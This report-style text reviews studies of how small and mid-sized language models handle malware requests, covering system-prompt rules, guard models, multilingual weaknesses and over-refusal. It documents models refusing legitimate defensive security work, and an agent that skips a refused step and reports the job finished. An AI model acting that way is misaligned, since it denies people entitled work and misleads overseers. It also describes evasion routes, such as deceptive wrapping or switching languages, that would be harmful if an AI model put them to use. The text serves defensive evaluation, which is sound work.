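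With this system prompt, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave almost no harmful answers, while Llama 3.2 3B still answered about 39% of the prompts harmfully. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the smaller models benefited most. This is doubtful because they used different prompts for the tests with and without the system prompt. One set consisted of prompt injections, which try to replace the operator's instructions with the attacker's, and the other of jailbreaks.

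| Model | 94 prompt injections, no defence | 73 jailbreaks, no defence | 74 harder jailbreaks, with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71% | 11% | Near 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34% | 1% | Near 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 49% | About 39% |

Without any defence, changing the prompts alone moved Qwen3 from 71% to 11% and Llama from 0% to 49%, so different prompts could also explain the change from the second column to the third. DeepSeek's model also had almost no room to improve on jailbreaks. The jailbreak rates without a defence are somewhat too low, because about a quarter of the runs for each of these models timed out and the percentages count those runs as safe.

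The most effective defence in that study, misleadingly called "self-defence", uses a second model to check each finished answer and block the harmful ones. It involves no instruction to the main model.

The study shows that a small model given a detailed set of rules can still answer more than a third of determined jailbreak attempts. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that such rules work only if the model follows them, and that a long list takes up part of the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

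A more specific set of rules worked well on larger models. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 requests that would violate international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The requests covered 161 rules, such as the ban on disguising soldiers as civilians. Each model received the requests first alone and then with a standard system prompt that listed prohibited acts and told the model to mention, where relevant, that they were illegal. Three of the models are open-weight, but none of those is small or mid-sized.

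Without the system prompt, the models refused between 89% and 100% of the requests. The system prompt raised the rate at which models both refused and explained why from 25% to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 71% to 93% for Mistral Large, and from 35% to 59% for Llama 3.3 70B. These gains came mostly from models explaining their refusals more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had already refused all 322 requests without the prompt.

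Mavi and colleagues also say that the system prompt corrected harmful answers from several models, but they don't publish overall refusal rates with it. Their figures prove an increase only for Mistral Large, which refused 286 requests without the system prompt and gave 300 explained refusals with it, so it refused at least 14 more.

The system prompt also reduced false refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model for which the paper gives a figure. The model answered 66% of harmless requests without the prompt and 94% with it. Mavi and colleagues contrast this with OR-Bench, where a general instruction to be safe and helpful made models refuse more harmless prompts, and attribute the difference to their narrower focus. This is a good reason to try an explicit rule about malware, which could also include what remains allowed, but it is not evidence that such a rule would work on a model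 with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers tested mostly simple, openly unlawful requests, and they warn that technical language and code remained a weakness. One request was for a drone program to find and attack hospitals, with the attack written as a function call. The models objected, but some still supplied part of the code. The paper gives no rate for such cases, so they may be rare, but they matter here because malware requests often use technical language and ask for code.

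### Keeping a model to its assigned job

Another way to test instructions is to give a model a narrow job and see whether it declines everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used 21 such assistants, with jobs that included helping a bank's customers and scheduling medical appointments. Each assistant's system prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave a standard reply for anything out of scope. The researchers then asked exam questions from MMLU, both openly and disguised to look relevant to the job. Nearly all the off-topic requests were harmless, so the test measures whether models obey a rule rather than whether they recognise harm.

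Some small models often failed to follow the rule even when the off-topic questions were undisguised. In English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of the undisguised questions and 2% of the disguised ones, while Qwen3 8B refused 99% and 46%, respectively. The two models are the same size and had the same rules, so the difference presumably comes from their training.

Lei and colleagues then tried two instructions placed after the user's message. One, P-ground, instructs the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and respond appropriately. The following table shows its effect in English.

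| Model | On-topic requests answered, before and after | Disguised off-topic requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (15 billion parameters) | 95%, 84% | 28%, 80% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73%, 80% | 76%, 99% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 74%, 37% | 18%, 69% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 85%, 86% | 24%, 97% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 100%, 98% | 4%, 85% |

The paper combines both kinds of result into one score, the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic requests answered (*A*) and the average refusal rate for open and disguised off-topic requests (*R*):

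score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

A model scores zero if it refuses every request or answers every request. With the added instruction, the score rose by 41 points for Llama 3.3, which is larger than mid-sized, and by 27 points for Qwen3. It fell by 13 points for Gemma, which refused more off-topic requests but answered barely a third of the on-topic ones. Being told to forget the text above may have led Gemma to disregard the user's question.

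The other instruction, Q-ground, has the model reduce the request to its simplest form before responding. With it, Qwen3 refused 73% of disguised requests instead of 24%, and Phi-4 refused 75% instead of 28%. Gemma hardly improved on disguised requests and refused far fewer open ones. The same method might help when someone hides a malware request inside a lesson or story, because restating the request could expose its purpose. It can't help if the request has been reworded to leave out any harmful purpose.

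These gains are much larger than the ones from Self-Reminder. The comparison is unfair, though, because the five models are bigger than any of the 59 that Wang and colleagues tested with the reminder, and because off-topic requests are easier to define than malicious ones. A bank's assistant can recognise that a mathematics problem has nothing to do with banking, but ransomware is a program, and a coding assistant is meant to write programs.

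Telling a model to think first isn't a dependable substitute for a clear rule. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, five of the seven refused fewer of the open off-topic questions in English, and the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 48%. The 4- and 30-billion-parameter models refused more. The researchers suspect that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request.

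Another of their experiments supports repeating the instruction during a conversation. Each conversation began with a disguised question that the model had previously accepted, followed by another disguised question. Phi-4, acting as a human resources assistant, refused 67% of disguised questions in fresh conversations but only 8% after accepting the first one. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate fell from 93% to 29%. The rules were still in the system prompt, so one bad answer seems to have made them less effective. The experiment didn't test whether repeating the instruction would have restored the refusals.

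### English or the user's language

An operator whose users write in several languages also has to choose which language to write the instruction in. English has an advantage because most models understand it best and received most of their refusal training in it. An instruction in the user's language might relate more directly to the request and make the model more likely to refuse in words the user can read. But a translation can lose the precise meaning of a rule, and a model that barely knows the language may not follow it.

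None of the studies discussed here compares the same instruction in English and in the user's language. Dahir's Somali test used a fixed English safety instruction but had no run without it, so the instruction may have helped a little or not at all. The notes Garg and colleagues wrote in Indian languages show that a cue in the user's language can work on models with 24 billion parameters or more, but an English cue might have worked just as well.

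The better language for the reminder probably depends on why the model fails to refuse. Sarvam-30B appears to recognise harmful requests in Hindi without always refusing them, so a reminder in either language might be enough. If a model can't understand the request, neither version will help it judge what the user wants.

The instruction's side effects can depend on the language of the request, whatever language the instruction is written in. When Lei and colleagues used P-ground with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the share of on-topic requests it answered rose slightly in English but fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An operator who tested the instruction only in English would have considered it a clear improvement, even though it left the assistant of little use to Hindi speakers.

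A direct test of this instruction would give each model the same malware requests and closely matched harmless ones in several languages. Each request would appear with no instruction, with the instruction in English, and with a translation of the instruction that native speakers had checked. Each would also appear with a neutral text of similar length and formality in each language, since even a polite introduction from a lawyer can change how often a model refuses. Researchers would also record whether users could read the refusals.

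Such a test would need more prompts than most of the multilingual studies have used. If the two versions of the instruction lead to different results on a share *d* of the prompts, and the true difference between their refusal rates is *δ*, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is approximately

(1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

With *d* at 15% and *δ* at 5 points, this requires about 470 harmful prompts in each language. Drawing separate conclusions about requests for code and requests for knowledge would require about 470 of each per language.

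## Screening requests before they reach the model

Telling a model to consider refusal first does little if it never learned what to refuse. Screening uses a separate program to decide which requests reach the model, so it can block harmful requests even when the model is poor at refusing them. But anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch the screening off.

### From request to answer

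A screening pipeline has up to five steps, of which the last is optional:

1. The operator's software sends the user's request to a guard model or checks it against a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words.
2. The guard returns a label, or a score for how likely the request is to be harmful.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold and either blocks the request or passes it on.
4. The main model receives the requests that pass and answers or refuses them.
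5. A second check can block a harmful answer before the user sees it.

Many guards are small language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", and the software can read the probability of each word. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a guard for Russian and English that picks the more probable word, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. An operator can set a different one. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of passing a harmful one, it is better to block when

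*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If passing a harmful request is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold should be 10%. Passing a harmful request is less serious if the main model would probably refuse it anyway. The rule also assumes that the guard's probabilities are accurate in every language, which is doubtful. Oblakov and colleagues did not adjust their threshold separately for Russian and English.

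The operator also has to decide what happens when the guard stops working. The software can let every request through, which removes the protection, or block every request, which stops the service.

### What each check can see

A check that runs before the main model can use only the request and perhaps the earlier conversation. It avoids running the main model on blocked requests, but its decision must be based on a prediction, from the wording, of what an answer would contain. Test collections disagree more about which requests are unsafe than about which answers are, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of guard models from Alibaba. The team suspects that the collections follow different policies, with some allowing borderline requests because the model may answer them safely and others counting them as unsafe.

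Only checking the answer can show whether the main model refused, or whether a request that looked like routine administration produced a program that locks files. Guard models may be trained on few examples of the latter. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) that safe requests with unsafe answers were uncommon in its human-labelled data, so it generated more of them artificially.

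Checking answers also has drawbacks. The user has to wait for the complete answer unless the guard can check it as it is generated. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard does this, with slightly lower accuracy. The guard may also block harmless answers. In one small test, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 40 of 71 safe replies. The 71 replies included 40 refusals, and it flagged 22 of those. The replies were written in character after jailbreak attempts, and the guard was given them without the requests.

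Neither check solves the problem of a job divided into innocent-looking parts.

### A small guard in front of 59 models

Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's 1-billion-parameter guard model, to screen requests to their 59 small models. It roughly halved the attack success rate for most ways of asking, a much larger reduction than their safety reminder achieved. But it lowered the success rate by only 2% for one attack, which surrounds the harmful question with a long, deceptive text and adds a string of characters chosen by computer. The researchers suggest that the deceptive parts keep the guard from recognising what the user wants.

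Llama Guard cut the attack success rate by about half, so it missed about half of the requests that the models would have answered harmfully. This figure is more informative than an overall catch rate because it leaves out requests that the models would have refused anyway.

Like the test of the reminder, this one didn't measure errors on harmless requests or include the attack that unfolds over several turns.

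A simpler filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, had more uneven results. It reduced the success of attacks using computer-generated strings to almost zero but made practically no difference to attacks written in natural, persuasive language, so a request for ransomware in ordinary sentences would get past it. The filter might also block ordinary text in a rare language, since its language model could assign that text a low probability too.

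### Filtering the answers

Gurung and colleagues, students at Aalborg, used a larger guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, to screen the answers to their role-play prompts instead of the prompts themselves. They blocked any answer that it labeled unsafe or controversial. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of harmful answers that the filter missed.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmful answers missed |
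|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 86.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Falcon 11B | 90.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 23.1% | 3.3% | 14% |

Phi-3-mini was one of the safer models without the filter and the least safe with it. The students don't explain this. Perhaps its harmful answers were milder, and so harder to classify.

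These large reductions mostly measure agreement between two guards. The students counted an answer as harmful only if Llama Guard 3 had flagged it, so any harmful answer that both guards missed doesn't appear in the table. They also tested only English prompts and didn't report how many harmless answers the filter would block. The guard had more parameters than four of the six models it protected, which makes it demanding to run on a laptop.

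### Guards that fit on an ordinary computer

Some guards are much smaller, such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has 0.6 billion parameters and about 1.1 gigabytes of weights. Oblakov and colleagues compared it with 34 other guards using the same set-up. Handling one request at a time, HiveTraceGuard-Pro took about 14 milliseconds, Llama Guard 3 1B about 21 and Qwen3Guard 8B about 153, all delays that users would hardly notice.

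The error rates below are for undisguised Russian requests from that comparison. They cover harmful requests of many kinds, not just malware.

| Guard | Parameters | Languages | Category for malware or code abuse | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 8 | Code abuse, but not optimised for it | 32% | 9% |
| PolyGuard Smol | 0.5 billion | 17 | Same categories as Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |
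| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 119 | None; hacking is a non-violent illegal act | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4 billion | 119 | None; hacking is a non-violent illegal act | 9% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 12 | Malware | 10% | 9% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 2 | None; returns only "safe" or "unsafe" | 5% | 2% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the lowest error rates, but its developers wrote this test and used it while building the guard. On the public tests alone, four of the other guards scored higher overall. The comparison is also unfair to Llama Guard and Nemotron, which don't officially support Russian. In English, the guards performed more similarly, although Llama Guard 3 1B was still the weakest of the six.

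Few of these guards have a separate category for malware. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, and the last is "Code Interpreter Abuse". The name suggests misuse of a tool that runs code, so a request for ransomware would presumably count as a non-violent crime instead. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* warns that the 1-billion-parameter version was not optimised for code abuse and recommends the 8-billion-parameter version. NVIDIA's categories do include malware, according to *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, a guide to the previous version.

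A guard without a malware category can still block malware requests. A separate category mainly helps an operator who wants to treat malware differently from other subjects, for example by blocking malware but allowing political subjects. Having the category doesn't show that the guard recognises malware reliably, and none of the published scores here measures malware requests alone, in any language.

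### Scores by language

A guard that supports many languages may protect some better than others. Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the guard flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the Qwen Team's F1 scores, out of 100, on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe.

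| Language | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | Qwen3Guard 4B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 73.8 |
| Spanish | 89.0 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 74.7 |
| Russian | 91.3 | 85.7 | 90.7 | 67.1 |
| Korean | 86.9 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 48.1 |
| Arabic | 84.9 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 40.5 |
| Indonesian | 74.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 52.2 |
| Average of 30 others | 78.6 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 40.7 |

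At the strict setting, the smallest guard nearly matched the larger ones in English but did worse than them in other languages. The loose setting lowered scores by 18 points in English and 44 in Arabic, so an operator who chose a threshold by testing only in English could end up with a much weaker screen for Arabic requests.

The strict setting isn't always better, however. On another multilingual test, in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard 4B averaged 86.8 with the loose setting and 79.6 with the strict one. The two tests use different boundaries between safe and unsafe. An operator has to decide which malware-related requests count as unsafe, then test the guard on requests labelled that way.

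*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also found that small guards' scores drop more outside English. On a general collection of safety prompts, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 84.7 in English, 72.9 on translations and 80.3 on text that mixed languages. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 87.9, 83.0 and 85.1. Much of PolyGuard's training data is machine-translated, as *PL-Guard* (2025) notes, so it may not fully reflect how people actually phrase requests in Polish or Thai. PolyGuard's developers added real conversations in several languages to try to reduce this problem.

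### Two defences in ten languages

Atil and colleagues tested two other defences in ten languages. One, "self-verification", is an instruction adapted from a method in which a model labels its own answers as harmful or harmless, and it needs no second model. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 200 plain HarmBench requests before and after adding the instruction. The "after" figures are calculated from the published percentage changes.

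| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.5%, 27.5% | 2.0%, 8.0% | 6.0%, 11.5% |
| Spanish | 16.0%, 25.0% | 5.0%, 2.5% | 8.5%, 5.0% |
| German | 17.0%, 28.0% | 4.5%, 5.0% | 13.5%, 7.0% |
| Chinese | 12.0%, 16.5% | 3.5%, 3.5% | 15.0%, 19.5% |
| Arabic | 15.5%, 11.0% | 7.5%, 4.5% | 19.0%, 24.0% |
| Turkish | 26.5%, 23.0% | 12.5%, 7.5% | 46.5%, 40.0% |
| Korean | 20.0%, 11.0% | 6.5%, 3.0% | 42.5%, 31.0% |
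| Bengali | 44.5%, 36.0% | 15.5%, 4.0% | 54.0%, 59.5% |
| Swahili | 17.0%, 3.0% | 39.5%, 31.0% | 45.0%, 30.0% |
| Telugu | 47.5%, 36.0% | 35.5%, 21.5% | 50.0%, 34.0% |

The instruction made all three models less safe in English. The effect was strongest for Qwen2.5 7B and appeared again on AdvBench, where that model's unsafe answers in English rose from 3 to 48 out of 520. Atil and colleagues suggest that the model is too weak at following instructions to benefit. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not why the model answered requests it had refused without the instruction. The instruction may have given the model a task other than refusing.

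Self-verification usually helped in languages where the models were already unsafe, but not enough to make them safe. Across all six models in the study, with and without jailbreaks, the unsafe rates before and after self-verification had a correlation of 0.88.

The second defence was a small classifier that labels finished answers as safe or unsafe. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, counting incoherent answers as unsafe. On other answers from the same model, the best versions had an F1 score of 0.89. On answers from the other five models, the best score was 0.68. That version caught 89% of the unsafe answers, but 45% of the answers it flagged were safe.

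The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the classifier worked much worse on unfamiliar models. Some of those models, such as GPT-4o, gave few unsafe answers to plain requests, and precision falls when unsafe answers are rarer. This may also be why the classifier scored well on answers to jailbreaks, many more of which were unsafe.

### The language of the guard's policy

Some guards let the operator write the policy, so the operator must also choose its language. In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, three chatbots answered 30 questions about seeking asylum, in both English and Farsi. Three guards then scored each answer twice, against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. The policy covered safety as well as matters such as accuracy and respect.

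The Glider guard changed its score by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, a closed model acting as a guard, switched between pass and fail for 10% to 21% of answers. FlowJudge changed its score by at least 2 points for at most 3%, but it may just have been lenient with everything, since it generally gave higher scores than the human reviewer.

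Glider also criticised answers for terms they didn't contain, and the researchers saw more of these inventions when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. GPT-5-nano marked 11 of 30 English answers from Mistral Small as failing under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi policy, while the human reviewer failed none. Translating the policy into the users' language would therefore not have made the guards reliably better or worse.

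This test was small and did not cover malware. A rule against ransomware is simpler than a policy on respectful advice to refugees, so its translation might matter less. Testing both versions of a policy before using either would still be sensible.

### When the guard and the model fail together

Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful requests and the main model refuses 70%. If their failures are independent, 6% of harmful requests get through (20% × 30%). If the guard's misses are all requests that the model would answer, 20% get through, and the model's refusals add no protection.

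The same formula covers both cases:

share that gets through = (share the model would answer) × (share of those that the guard misses)

In testing, Llama Guard 3 1B missed about half of the harmful requests for most attacks. If the model behind it refused 70% of the requests that reached it, about 15% of the total would get through.

The guard and the model can fail on the same requests if both are weak in the same language. Suppose half of the harmful requests are in English, where the guard catches 95% and the model refuses 95%. The other half are in a language where the guard catches 65% and the model refuses 45%. On average, the guard still catches 80% and the model refuses 70%. Even if failures are independent within each language, 0.25% of the English requests and about 19% of the others get through. The overall share is nearly 10%, instead of the 6% calculated from the averages, and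 an attacker who knows about the weakness can send every request in the second language.

Guards and main models often have similar weaknesses. Qwen3Guard is a retrained Qwen3 model, and Nemotron 3.5 is a retrained Gemma 3. An operator who puts Qwen3Guard in front of Qwen3 is therefore using two models that learned their languages from largely the same text. A guard and a main model can also share a weakness to framing. If a request contains no words that make it sound harmful, both will probably treat it as routine work.

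In Mozilla.ai's tests, a guard missed a weakness in the main model. The human reviewer scored Mistral Small's answers lower in Farsi than in English, with averages of 3.55 and 4.10 out of 5. FlowJudge, the guard, scored them higher in Farsi when it used the English policy, at 4.65 compared with 4.20.

A guard from a different developer may miss fewer of the harmful requests that the main model answers, though both developers probably trained mostly on English. An operator can measure this by collecting those requests in each language and counting how many the guard catches.

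### Translating before screening

An operator could translate every request into English for the guard and still send the original to the main model. This should help most with very small guards, which lose the most accuracy outside English. It would also make the guard's failures somewhat less tied to the main model's, because the guard would no longer depend on knowing the user's language.

Good translation seems to preserve most of the harmful meaning. Kumar and colleagues had people label English texts and their translations into 16 languages as harmful or safe, and the majority labels almost always matched (agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But those translations were from English, while the operator would need to translate into English, often from slang or text that mixes languages. A translation model small enough to run locally may be poor in the same languages where the guard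 needs help.

Small errors in reading a request can hide its harmful purpose. When Wang and colleagues tested a defence that splits words into unusual fragments, one model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless answer. A similar translation error would be more dangerous, because the guard would check the harmless version while the main model received the original.

Translation can also make a judge less accurate. In preliminary tests, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o labelled answers more accurately in the original language than in English translation. They give no figures. GPT-4o also handles these languages far better than a guard with 0.6 billion parameters does, so a small guard could be more accurate on the English translation.

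Screening both versions and blocking a request if either looks harmful would catch more harmful requests but also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly flag almost 4%.

### How many blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even a guard with a 2% false alarm rate can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the guard catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would then flag 80 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones.

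| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Seven in ten blocked requests are legitimate. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the guard would block 8 of them and about 200 legitimate ones.

Published F1 scores can hide this problem because many test collections contain a large share of harmful requests. Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.86 on an English collection where more than half of the requests were harmful. It scored 0.60 on the undisguised Russian requests, although it caught 90% of the harmful ones and flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Only 345 of those 4,579 requests were harmful, so at these rates the guard flagged about 310 harmful requests and 380 harmless ones.

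A 2% false alarm rate is also optimistic for some guards. It matches the best result in the Russian comparison. Across all the tests Oblakov and colleagues ran, many of them deliberately difficult, the median guard flagged 22.7% of harmless texts and missed 22.2% of harmful ones.

These errors affect some users more than others. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless answers in one Russian test, but 37.3% of harmless answers about cybercrime in another. A malware analyst could run into such a guard every day, even though people who ask about topics like recipes will rarely notice it.

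## Refusing legitimate security work

A company that finds ransomware on its network needs to know how the ransomware got in, how it survives a restart and which files it locks. An attacker needs the same information to write ransomware. Defenders also study captured malware, check whether a newly reported flaw affects their own servers, and sometimes attack those servers with permission, so their requests can match an attacker's word for word.

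A refusal rate alone therefore means little, since a program that replied "no" to everything would refuse 100% of malware requests. Researchers also need to measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model that never refuses to give a recipe may still refuse to explain how a virus spreads.

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) was an early test of this kind. It paired an existing set of requests for help with cyberattacks with harmless security requests that look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the harmless requests, but CodeLlama 70B, a larger comparison model, refused 70%. CodeLlama 70B had also refused far more of the attack requests than the rest of its family did, but its refusals of harmless requests suggest that much of this apparent improvement was indiscriminate.

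### Requests from a defensive competition

Real requests from defenders are hard to obtain because companies rarely publish them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The contest permitted everything the students were trying to do, so every request a model refused was legitimate.

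The three models, all from 2024, refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Only the Llama model is open-weight, and it is too large to count as mid-sized, so its rate serves just as a comparison for the models people run on laptops.

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they counted vague or generic help as well as flat refusals. The phrases included warnings about misuse, so some of the 291 refusals may have been useful answers with a caution attached.

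Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but their percentages imply that only about 5% of the conversations, roughly 120, contained any of the words. Those conversations account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also sorted requests by keyword instead of testing reworded versions of the same requests, so the two groups may differ in what the students wanted as well as in wording.

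Another of their results supports this. A classifier that predicted refusals using only the presence of the listed words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.83. The models seem to refuse based on how closely the whole request resembles a harmful one, so a defender can't prevent refusals by avoiding a few words.

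Stating authorisation didn't help either. Students who mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did neither. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself caused some of the refusals, because the first difference could arise from people explaining themselves when a request is delicate. Requests with both security vocabulary and a claim of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, but that figure appears to rest on only about ten conversations.

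The models most often refused requests for some of the work that matters most in an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (closing off ways in) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. A student can reword a refused request or do the job by hand, but an automated agent may skip the step. Campbell and colleagues warn that it could then report the job as finished.

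The nearest equivalent for small models is Neuwinger and colleagues' test of Apertus. Depending on its training, the model refused between almost none and two thirds of harmless cybersecurity prompts. A small model can evidently do much better or much worse than the three in the competition study.

### Scores that combine refusal with help

Sorting requests into harmful and harmless is difficult in security, because many fall in between. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, a test from November 2026, built 430 tasks around known software flaws and divided each into three separate jobs:

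1. In the analysis, the model finds and explains a flaw.
2. In the proof of concept, it shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
3. In the exploit, it uses the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as running code on someone else's server.

The researchers count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. For proofs of concept, three security experts rated how close a correct answer would bring an attacker to doing damage, from 1 (it only shows that the flaw can be reached) to 4 (it does the damage, or nearly does). For the main results, the researchers count proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe jobs and 703 risky ones.

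An experiment supports that dividing line. Two models tried to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. Given a proof of concept rated 4, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. Given one rated 3, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14 without it. Individual cases can still be unclear, since pairs of experts put the same proof of concept on opposite sides of the line about 18% of the time.

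The test's main score is called refusal quality:

refusal quality = (share of safe jobs accepted) + (share of risky jobs refused) − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores 0. The table compares some of the models with three fixed rules that need no judgement.

| Model or rule | Safe jobs accepted | Risky jobs refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
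| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Accept every analysis, refuse the rest | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

None of the ten models beat the third rule. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky job, but they also refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts considered safe. These five models' refusal rates across all safe jobs ranged from 28% to 62%.

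The open-weight models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3) refused only 15 of 3,870 jobs. They completed 62% to 68% of the safe jobs whose results the researchers could check, and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. This report uses all three as larger comparison models. The study tested no small or mid-sized models, so it doesn't show whether models that fit on a laptop are equally permissive.

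The providers' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, by blocking the request or switching it to another model. The models themselves wrote only 28 of the 5,614 refusals. Comparing closed and open models therefore mostly means comparing services that have a filter with models that don't, and it gives little evidence about which models are better trained to refuse.

Saebo and colleagues also added explanations to 50 of the tasks, such as a university assignment or a penetration test (an attack that the owner has agreed to). With the honest explanation that the work was for an assignment, Opus 5.5 accepted 37.0% of safe jobs, down from 53.4% without it, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky jobs, down from 54.5%. Results for three other models, including DeepSeek's, hardly changed.

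Treating all exploits as risky is reasonable for a public service but wrong for users such as penetration testers, who write exploits for a living. A model that scored zero, as GLM did, would do what they need. Each model also did each job only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched its *Safety Index* on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which excludes disputed cases. It combines five tests, including one on cybersecurity and one that applies common tricks for getting past refusals. Another is based on FORTRESS, which, according to its developer Scale Labs, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without any added classifier, so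 their scores reflect the protection someone would get by downloading the model.

The index is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the rate of help with harmless ones. Because it gives refusals more weight, it can rank two models in the opposite order from refusal quality. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 75% and answers 92%. The second has the higher refusal quality, 0.67 to 0.65. If the index counted refusals twice as much as help, the first would score higher on it, 87 to 81.

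Giving refusals extra weight makes sense for the serious subjects the index covers. It would be a poor way to choose a model for malware analysts, whose requests are mostly the ambiguous kind the index leaves out.

### Harmless requests in Indian languages

False refusals also vary by language, though the evidence isn't about security. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health. Two of the models, Mistral 7B (version 0.2) and Qwen1.5 7B, are small, and the rest are closed or larger.

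Each language had 125 harmless control prompts, and Mistral refused 77 of those in Punjabi. One sample question in the paper asks for the capital of Kerala. The resulting refusal rate of 61.6% (95% interval about 53% to 70%) is the highest in the study. An appendix describes it as a share of "Punjabi prompts", but the table it comes from covers only the control prompts.

| Model | Language | Harmless prompts refused |
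|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Punjabi | 61.6% |
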